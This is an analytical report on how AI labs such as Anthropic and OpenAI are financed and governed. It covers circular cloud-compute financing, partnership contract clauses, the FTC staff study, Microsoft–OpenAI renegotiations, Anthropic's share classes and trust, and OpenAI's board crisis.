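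Critics call such arrangements circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in a lab, and the lab spends it on the cloud company's computing services. Supplying them costs the cloud company 60 cents in chips, electricity and staff. The cloud company then has 60 cents less cash and owns shares it bought for $1. It has recorded $1 of sales and 40 cents of operating profit, although nobody outside the two companies has bought anything.

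If the lab then sells shares to someone else at a higher price, the cloud company can also record a gain on its stake. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its stake in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

Critics worry that investors treat the $1 of sales as evidence of demand and pay for more data centres because of it. Reuters described Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google as "increasingly circular". The cloud companies' large order books can also look like evidence of broad demand, even though a few customers account for much of the total. Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* quotes reporting by The Information that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the future revenue Amazon's cloud business has under contract. OpenAI's added $100 billion made up more than 80% of one period's increase.

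Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to a closed loop. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, at 9% interest, to cover lease payments on equipment. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price. The financing therefore costs Anthropic's other shareholders more when its business is doing badly. At the discounted price, a $1 billion note would become shares worth about $1.18 billion.

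Defenders answer that suppliers have always helped customers buy expensive equipment, much as carmakers lend to drivers. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs to offer this kind of support to compete with Nvidia, which also backs financing for some large buyers. A supplier that knows the equipment may also judge the risk better than a bank can. But such knowledge did little to protect the telecoms manufacturers that lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost the money when those customers failed.

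Comparing each supplier's investment with the purchases tied to it gives a rough measure of the loop.

| Supplier and lab | Invested so far, as a share of purchases | If the supplier pays all it has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 12% | 30% |
| Google and Anthropic | 18% | 26–35% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | 11% (first $15 billion) | 36% |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5% | 5% |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | 0% | 0% |

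The seller's own investment could fund at most about a third of the promised purchases. The rest has to come from customers, other investors or lenders. Anthropic's customers pay it enough to cover its current computing bills. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing. Some of those customers are also its suppliers, so some of the money could still be circulating between them, but the figures make it hard to argue that investors' money is creating most of the demand.

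The contracts for later years are different because nobody has yet bought the answers those data centres will produce. Anthropic's ability to pay depends on growth that its investors are also betting on.

### When the supplier depends on the lab

Amazon built its Rainier data-centre campus to train and run Anthropic's models. Before construction, Anthropic needed Amazon more than Amazon needed any single customer. Once a supplier has built a data centre and filled it with chips for one lab, it has to find another user if the lab leaves or cannot pay. Either side can then use the other's sunk costs to press for better terms, which economists call a hold-up problem.

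The supplier's risk depends on how easily other customers could use the equipment. Nvidia's processors run almost any developer's software, so their owner can rent them to someone else. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA sees a higher risk in Google's AI chips, called TPUs, because fewer customers use them. The same reasoning applies to Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses heavily.

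SpaceX is the clearest example of a dependent supplier. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX owns a competing lab, xAI, and Elon Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" three months before SpaceX agreed in May to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. From early 2027 either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so that year Anthropic could lose a great deal of computing capacity and SpaceX could lose about a third of its revenue.

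Guarantees shift some of this risk from lenders to guarantors. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and what the equipment sells for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom could owe at most about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, points out that such guarantees can make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the financial system.

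A supplier's funding problems can also disrupt a lab's computing purchases. Anthropic warned investors that some of its providers rely on outside finance to buy chips, and that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if they lost that finance. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that partners run for it. This makes it less dependent on cloud companies that sell competing models, but it takes on more of the risk of having too much capacity.

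Renting computing capacity at short notice avoids long commitments but is expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. This was one of the main reasons it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

### Investors with money in rival labs

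Nvidia holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and in xAI through SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft each back both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns one frontier developer and more than a tenth of another. Among financial investors, ICONIQ Capital has stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, and D1 Capital has stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX.

An investor with stakes in two rivals may learn things from one that would help the other. Suppliers can learn more than most shareholders. A cloud company has to know how much capacity a lab wants and when in order to plan a data centre, and this gives it a fair idea of when the lab will train its next model. Reuters notes that cloud providers that sell Claude also see Anthropic's pricing. A venture fund usually sees less, unless it has a seat on the board. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts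 of interest and affect its access to computing.

Shared ownership can also weaken the incentive to compete. Suppose Google wins a customer from Anthropic, and the customer is worth $1 of profit to either company. Google gains the dollar but loses 13.7 cents through its stake in Anthropic, for a net gain of about 86 cents. It also loses whatever it earned by supplying Anthropic with computing for that customer. If that was 20 cents, the net gain falls to about 66 cents. In this example, the supply contract reduces Google's incentive to compete more than the stake does.

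Nvidia has an incentive to favour competition between labs, because it earns far more from selling chips than from a stake of a few per cent, and it sells more chips when several labs are competing. A fund with small holdings in two labs, by contrast, has a reason to prefer less intense competition between them, but usually has no way to bring that about.

There is little sign so far that these stakes have made the labs compete less. Google took the lead on Epoch AI's index with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, more than two years after it first invested in Anthropic. SpaceX kept releasing Grok models while renting out Colossus 1. Weaker competition would more likely show up in prices, or in how a supplier divides scarce chips between its own lab and a rival's, but outsiders can't see private discounts or the queue for capacity.

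## Reading the partnership contracts

In July 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. In April 2026, after three renegotiations, it won the right to sell all its products through any cloud. In the years between, its contracts with Microsoft kept it from simply taking its business elsewhere. A reader could not have learned this from a list of shareholders, because Microsoft never owned a majority of OpenAI in that time.

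### Clauses that give influence without ownership

A revenue share gives the investor a percentage of the lab's sales, whether or not the lab makes a profit, which makes a price war harder for the lab to afford. Suppose a lab sells $100 worth of answers that cost $60 to compute. A 15% share takes $15 and leaves the lab $25. If the lab cuts its price by a fifth to win customers, it keeps only $8 on the same answers, instead of the $20 it would keep without the revenue share.

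An exclusive hosting clause requires the lab to run its models on one cloud, and an exclusive resale clause requires it to sell them through only one. A parity clause is milder because it lets the lab sell elsewhere, but the lab must give the investor's cloud each model as early as any other outlet gets it, with the same features and prices.

Technology rights let the investor use the lab's models, code or methods in its own products. These rights matter when a partnership breaks down. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

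A right of first refusal on computing requires the lab to offer a contract to the investor before signing with another supplier. Rival suppliers then have less reason to prepare a good offer, because the investor can usually take the contract by matching it.

Consultation rights let the investor give its views before the lab makes certain decisions. Information rights let it see confidential material such as sales, customer numbers or plans for new data centres. Neither includes a veto, but an investor that also builds AI models can use early knowledge of a launch to prepare a competing product.

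The last kind of term requires the lab to spend all or much of the investment on the investor's services. This limits the lab's choice of supplier even without an exclusivity clause, because the lab can't spend that money with another cloud provider.

### What FTC staff found in three partnerships

Most of these clauses are confidential, and the best evidence about them comes from the FTC staff study of January 2025. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. Each of the five companies had to hand over five sets of material:

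- the agreements and the strategic reasons for them
- evidence of the partners' influence on each other's decisions, including product launches, prices and hiring
- senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition
- documents since January 2022 on exclusivity and privileged access
- anything they had given to other governments about the deals

The companies supplied documents until September 2024. According to the FTC press release, the commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the report, though two dissented from parts of it.

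All three partnerships required the lab to spend money on its investor's cloud services. FTC staff cited press reports that Anthropic had committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google. Amazon's first investment was also $4 billion, and Google had invested $2.55 billion, so in 2023 each investor could expect to get all its money back as cloud sales. One cloud company had said publicly that a separate team negotiated the cloud contract, but internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the contract and the investment as linked. One company listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another document described the risk as limited, because the company could resell the equipment or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

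Press reports also described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, including a share of the labs' direct sales through their own APIs. The documents confirmed this for more than one partnership. At least one lab had to keep its models on the partner's cloud at parity with its own API, so it could not launch a model on its own API first or reserve a much better one for its direct customers. One cloud company had sought parity in features, prices, marketing and sales staff commissions.

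In return, the labs got computing at a discount, technical support and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Some discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, which can themselves be large. Google, for example, publicly offered about 56% off some AI hardware to customers who committed for three years. Staff had no data on the private discounts other large customers receive, so they couldn't tell whether the labs' terms were unusual.

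The cloud companies learned a great deal about their partners, including their model specifications and development methods. One respondent called employees who worked inside the partner company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company received its partner's weekly revenue trends, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI infrastructure needs. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

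The published study leaves out the terms of the revenue shares, the size of the discounts and the names of the companies behind most quotations. It shows that one cloud company had a right to give input on certain decisions, but the FTC blacked out which decisions. A phrase such as "at least one partnership" could refer to any of the three, so the study can't be used to show that Amazon, for example, has consultation rights at Anthropic. The clauses it describes may also come from different contracts, so combining them could make the contracts look more restrictive than they are.

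Staff found no violation of the law, but they had not set out to look for one. According to the cover, the report does not assess whether anyone acted illegally, so no one can fairly cite it as clearing a company or as a finding of misconduct.

### Inputs, switching costs and sensitive information

Staff named three concerns about how the partnerships might affect competition. One was access to inputs. A cloud company with a stake in one lab might give other labs less computing power, and an exclusive contract might deprive rival clouds of a customer large enough to help them grow. In 2023 one of the companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding chips.

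These documents are good evidence of a shortage but weak evidence that anyone withheld chips to hurt a rival. In October 2024, Amazon said that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply at almost every company. Staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate skilled engineers in a few firms but did not reach a conclusion.

The evidence on switching costs is stronger. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them in December 2020. A lab that uses Amazon's own chips has to write code for Amazon's Neuron software, which doesn't work with other chips, so leaving Amazon's cloud also means rewriting that code. Cloud companies may also charge fees for moving large amounts of data out. The FTC staff blog listed the effects of cloud credits, committed spending and these fees among the questions the study had not answered.

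The third concern was that the cloud companies could gain sensitive information about their partners, since all three sell competing models. One respondent's internal document described a risk that cloud companies would "clone" their partners' research. Cloud companies can also learn about labs they have no partnership with. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024, and the company running such a catalogue can see how much customers use each model. Staff did not establish how often information from a partnership reached a cloud company's own model developers, or what effect it had when it did.

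### Microsoft and OpenAI up to January 2025

The two companies confirmed Microsoft's exclusivity in January 2023, when Microsoft announced that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Microsoft also agreed not to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) without OpenAI, a restriction that lasted until October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though the contract had its own definition.

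On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity had become a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now use other clouds if Microsoft declined to supply the capacity, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI’s Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity*. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The change coincided with Stargate, a data-centre project. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were the equity funders, and Microsoft was only a technology partner, according to Data Center Dynamics.

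This change gave OpenAI freedom only over where it trained and ran its models. Its API remained exclusive to Azure, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2030. The two companies continued to share revenue with each other, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services.

### Windsurf and the reach of a technology licence

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made AI software for programmers, for a reported $3 billion. Microsoft sold a competing product, GitHub Copilot, and had said in its January statement that it had rights to use OpenAI's technology, including models and infrastructure, in products "like Copilot". Press reports said that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology and that the two companies failed to agree on an exception.

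The purchase collapsed in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion. Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest of the company.

If the reports are right, Microsoft stopped a purchase without having a veto over it. A licence that requires a lab to share the technology it buys affects the lab's decision even if the investor never objects. Suppose a coding tool is worth $4 billion to a lab that has exclusive use of it, but only $2 billion if the lab's largest competitor in that market can use the same technology. A lab that has to share would lose $1 billion by paying $3 billion, so it would decide not to buy.

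The reports relied on unnamed sources, and the contract is not public, so the cause is plausible but unproven. Microsoft's January statement also doesn't settle whether its rights covered technology OpenAI acquired by buying another company.

### The restructuring agreement of October 2025

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft supported the conversion as part of a new agreement on 28 October 2025. The changes in the table come from OpenAI's (2025) announcement.

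| Subject | Change | Who gained freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Computing supply | Microsoft lost its right of first refusal | OpenAI |
| Azure purchase | OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services | Neither; Microsoft gained sales and OpenAI tied up future spending |
| Models and products | Microsoft's rights extended to 2032, including models built after AGI | Microsoft |
| Research methods | Microsoft's rights end in 2030, or earlier if a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI, by 2030 |
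| Consumer hardware | Microsoft has no rights to it | OpenAI |
| Products made with other companies | Allowed in some cases; those sold as an API must run on Azure | OpenAI |
| Declaring AGI | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | Microsoft, which no longer depends on OpenAI's word |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Allowed, alone or with other partners | Microsoft |
| US national security customers | OpenAI may serve them through any cloud | OpenAI |
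| Open-weight models | OpenAI may release those that meet set capability criteria | OpenAI |

OpenAI gained in more rows than Microsoft did, but Microsoft kept its API exclusivity, which was worth more than several of OpenAI's gains. Business customers who already used Amazon's or Google's cloud still had to go through Azure to build OpenAI's models into their software.

The AGI clause ended Microsoft's exclusive rights once AGI was reached, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare it early. Requiring a panel to verify any declaration removed much of that incentive, and with the extension to 2032, Microsoft would keep access to later models even after one was verified. The announcement did not include the definition of AGI or identify who would choose the panel.

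The research clause covers confidential methods and models kept for internal use. It doesn't cover model architecture, weights, the code for fine-tuning and running models, or data-centre technology, and Microsoft keeps its rights to those. A reader who took "research" in its everyday sense would greatly overestimate what Microsoft loses in 2030.

Microsoft is now free to build AGI, but if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within compute thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they were unlikely to affect Microsoft soon.

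### How the exclusivity ended in 2026

Amazon's investment in OpenAI in February 2026 tested the API clause within four months. Marketing Edge, citing Reuters, reported that Amazon would also become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. On the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their agreement had not changed (Microsoft, 2026). Azure remained the exclusive host of "stateless" APIs and would continue to host Frontier, even when Amazon sold it. The revenue share also applied to sales through other clouds, so Microsoft would earn money from a competitor's customers.

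A stateless API treats every request as new, so the customer's software must resend the earlier conversation each time. A stateful system keeps a record of what an AI agent has done, which helps with long tasks that use several tools or wait for a person's approval. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that OpenAI and Amazon planned a stateful system, which fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right. The October announcement had mentioned "API exclusivity" without the word "stateless". Either the contract already made the distinction and the announcement left it out, or OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a narrow reading when the Amazon deal required one.

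The arrangement lasted two months, until Microsoft announced an amendment on 27 April that let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and products appear on Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. The amendment so partly permitted what was already happening, but OpenAI clearly gained the most freedom from it. OpenAI can also license its technology to others, because Microsoft's rights, which still run to 2032, are no longer exclusive.

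The new payment terms could favour either company, depending on when AGI arrives. Under the October agreement, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a revenue share until the panel verified AGI. It now pays until 2030 regardless of technical progress, at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* describes this as the end of OpenAI's right to stop paying once it reached AGI. Microsoft gains two years of payments if a panel would have verified AGI in 2028, but OpenAI gains if AGI is still far off in 2030, because it would have had to keep paying under the old terms. Microsoft has also stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

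Microsoft used its freedom too. In June 2026 it was building its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

OpenAI still depends on Microsoft, even though their exclusivity has ended. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports from Microsoft's accounts that the company recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and that OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. The $24.1 billion is more than OpenAI's total revenue for calendar 2025. OpenAI can now choose other suppliers and distributors without asking Microsoft, but it would struggle to replace Microsoft quickly.

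### Anthropic's contracts with several clouds

Anthropic named Amazon its "primary" cloud provider in 2023 and its primary training partner in 2024. "Primary" does not mean exclusive, and Anthropic was also buying from Google at the time. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion combined, including $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. None of the three has more than 44% of that total. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists five more suppliers with large contracts, including SpaceX and AMD.

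A minimum purchase restricts a lab differently from an exclusivity clause. Suppose a lab needs $12 billion of computing a year and has promised to buy $10 billion of it from one cloud. A rival offers the same service for 30% less. The lab can move only $2 billion of its work, which saves $600 million instead of the $3.6 billion it would save by moving everything. If its needs fall to $9 billion, it can't save anything by moving and pays for $1 billion of capacity it doesn't use.

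Minimum purchases restrict a lab most when business is bad. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic remains bound to its suppliers. The suppliers have obligations too, since Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity.

Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Such a condition would give a lab that needs the money a reason to put products that sell quickly ahead of slower research, even if Google never comments on the lab's plans.

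Using several clouds gives a lab more bargaining power and makes it harder for one supplier to cut it off. But it also lets more competitors learn about the lab's needs and customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, and their share had more than quadrupled by the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has avoided the kind of exclusivity OpenAI accepted in 2019, but it still faces the switching costs and information risks that FTC staff described.

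### A checklist for a new deal

A press release is a summary that both companies have approved, so it tends to describe what each of them gains. These questions help to find the restrictions:

1. **Is there a signed contract?** "Definitive agreement" means there is. "Letter of intent" usually means that the main terms are not yet binding.
2. **What do "exclusive", "primary" and "first" cover?** Look for the product, the type of customer and the end date. Microsoft's April 2026 announcement did not say how long OpenAI's products must be on Azure before they appear elsewhere.
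3. **Which technology can the investor use, and until when?** Check for models, weights, methods and products separately. Releases seldom mention technology that the lab acquires later, the issue in the Windsurf case.
4. **Who pays a share of revenue to whom?** The percentage is usually missing. The April announcement kept OpenAI's percentage the same and added a cap, but gave neither number.
5. **Is the purchase a minimum or a maximum, and over how many years?** OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gave no period for the $250 billion of Azure services, so nobody could work out an annual amount from it.
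6. **What has to happen before the investor pays?** "Up to" often means that part of the money depends on revenue, data-centre capacity or a share offering.
7. **What can the investor see, and on what must the lab consult it?** Press releases almost never answer this, and the FTC had to use compulsory orders to find out.
8. **How does either side get out?** Notice periods, fees for moving data and rights that continue after the contract ends are usually missing too.

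Readers can answer some of these questions later from legal filings. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its share registration, but the table of contractual obligations was blank when the filing became public on 26 October 2026, according to National Law Review. Anthropic filled it in a week later. If a lab is private, its publicly traded partner's accounts are often the better source. Microsoft, for example, disclosed in its annual report how much revenue it receives from OpenAI.

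## Testing who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon owned about 14.7% of Anthropic when the lab's shares began trading in November 2026, but it had no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Seven of Anthropic's founders jointly hold one share that earns no profits and carries 50.1% of the votes. A list of the largest stakes would put Amazon first and omit the founders' share.

Control is easier to find with four questions, taken in this order:

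1. Who elects the directors? The board appoints the chief executive and has to approve the largest deals, so the charter's rules on board seats come first.
2. Who can remove them? The power to appoint directors is worth little if someone else can dismiss them the next day.
3. Who can block a sale of the company or a change to its charter? Under the law of Delaware, where both labs are incorporated, either step normally needs the approval of the board and then of a majority of shareholder votes. Anyone who commands one of the two has a veto.
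4. Who could stop the company by withholding something it needs, such as computing, money or staff? This is dependence and not control, but it can force a board to back down whatever the charter says.

Adding the answers together makes no sense because, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns, Anthropic's founders and the trust that picks most of its directors have power over different votes.

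### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic adopted its present voting structure for the November offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
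| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and they would keep their say over the Class F vote even if they gave away 98%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. For now, they also have votes from their own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts these at 1.6% of all votes per founder after the offering, so the seven would have about 61% in total if they voted together.

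Inside the founders' company, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if six founders divided three against three and 70% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, the proposal would receive 70% of the total.

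Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Until then, each departure leaves the same power with fewer people. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes. After Class F lapses, Class A holders would decide general matters, but the trust would still elect most of the board because Class T has no expiry date.

### The trust that elects most directors

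Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with five trustees who had no financial stake in the company. By listing day, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, The Tech Portal reported. The other three seats are filled by a general vote, which the founders control through their share.

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It can only replace its directors with people willing to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The claim about stopping decisions overstates the trust's direct power, since trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the registration statement.

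Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the founders formally choose them. Four of the five seats had occupants in late October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

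The trust also advises managers on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees built a career in AI safety research, which supports his view.

The trust has been slow to use its main power. At the end of 2025 it had appointed only two of the five directors. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, took the fourth of its seats. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.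 The trust's appointees therefore held a majority on the board for at most seven weeks in its first three years. Anyone checking a structure like this should count the directors in office as well as the seats in the charter.

### Who can alter the trust

Published accounts differ on this question, partly because Anthropic has changed its charter. Longterm Wiki (2026), a database that relies on automated fact-checking, records an earlier version in which changing the trust needed either 85% of the voting power or a vote that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock. In the September 2026 version, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Neither Anthropic nor the trust had published the trust agreement by early October, but loops presumes that it gives shareholders another way to dissolve the trust.

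Mowshowitz read the registration statement for the listing and concluded that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee them. If he is right, Amazon and Google have no part in that decision. His account is the most relevant of these because it covers the structure that took effect in November.

### Amazon's votes before and after a sale

Suppose Amazon sells all its 1.92 billion shares to one unrelated pension fund, so that they become voting Class A shares. A founder's holding of about 240 million shares made up 3.2% of Class A after the offering, so there were about 7.5 billion Class A shares in all. The fund's portion of the general vote would be

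49.9% × 1.92 / (7.5 + 1.92) = 10.2%

Amazon has no votes before or after the sale. The fund would own 14.7% of Anthropic and cast about 10% of the votes. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes, so the share held by Class A holders other than the fund would fall from 49.9% to 39.7%. If Class F had already lapsed, the fund would cast about 20%.

The shares that Amazon can't vote would gain votes if it sold them to an unaffiliated buyer, but not if it moved them to an Amazon subsidiary. Amazon may have to wait to sell, since holders of more than 0.5% of Anthropic agreed not to sell for up to 365 days after the offering.

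### Blocking a sale of Anthropic, or cutting it off

A merger needs both a board majority and a shareholder majority, so the founders' company and the directors elected by the trust can each block one, but neither can force one through alone. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

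Amazon and Google probably have one veto, over amendments to Anthropic's charter that would harm the rights of their Class N shares. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on such amendments, even if the class otherwise has no votes, and the two companies hold roughly two thirds of Class N. They could probably block an amendment that stopped Class N from gaining votes on a sale, but they couldn't use this right to choose a director or change Anthropic's plans.

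Withholding computing power would give a supplier much more leverage. At the end of 2025 Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google, though its new deal with Microsoft included an option on up to one gigawatt of extra capacity, as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported. A year later, Amazon was unlikely to cut Anthropic off suddenly because it had a long contract, but SpaceX posed a greater risk because its contract had a short notice period. No supplier can choose Anthropic's board, though losing any of the largest suppliers would seriously disrupt the company's work.

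### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

Since OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has had the sole power to appoint all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and it can also remove them. This power doesn't depend on the Foundation's stake, which was about 26% at the time. The Foundation can also block a sale or a new charter, because both need the approval of directors it can replace.

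The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do, but OpenAI's two boards overlap far more than Anthropic's trustees and board do. After the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, including Sam Altman, its chief executive. If the business's board had governed badly, the power to remove it would have rested mostly with its own members.

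The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court over the conversion. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. In October they agreed not to oppose the new structure, on conditions that included these:

- On safety and security questions, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
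- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require protective measures, and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe meetings of the business's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the other board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

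The committee's power to halt a release is more specific than any power held by Anthropic's trustees, who would have to act through the board. The two attorneys general also have a continuing role. But two separate directors are a weak safeguard on a board of about eight, and the attorneys general can enforce a condition only if they learn that OpenAI has broken it.

### Microsoft's formal rights and Musk's lawsuit

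Microsoft has no seat on either board. It had a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board after the crisis of November 2023 but gave that up in July 2024. Its stake, about 27% in October 2025, was too small to block an ordinary majority vote alone. Its influence came from its contracts and from OpenAI's need for its consent to the conversion, which let Microsoft ask for better terms in return.

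Elon Musk tried to undo the conversion in court. He had co-founded OpenAI, donated roughly $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had funded and that Microsoft had helped them. He also led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, but OpenAI's board rejected it. By then he had a competing lab, xAI, so he stood to gain commercially if OpenAI lost.

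In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not change the Foundation's powers. It also did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its early donors or whether the conversion was proper.

### The five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their legal authority was clear because the nonprofit controlled the business and no investor had a vote. Microsoft heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

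By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board stepped down. Many employees had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Altman was back by Wednesday, and three of those four directors left the board.

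The directors had the legal power to keep Altman out, and nobody had outvoted them or gone to court. But if they had kept him out, they would soon have been governing a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave credible, because Microsoft had the computing power and the rights to OpenAI's technology that the employees would need to continue their work elsewhere.

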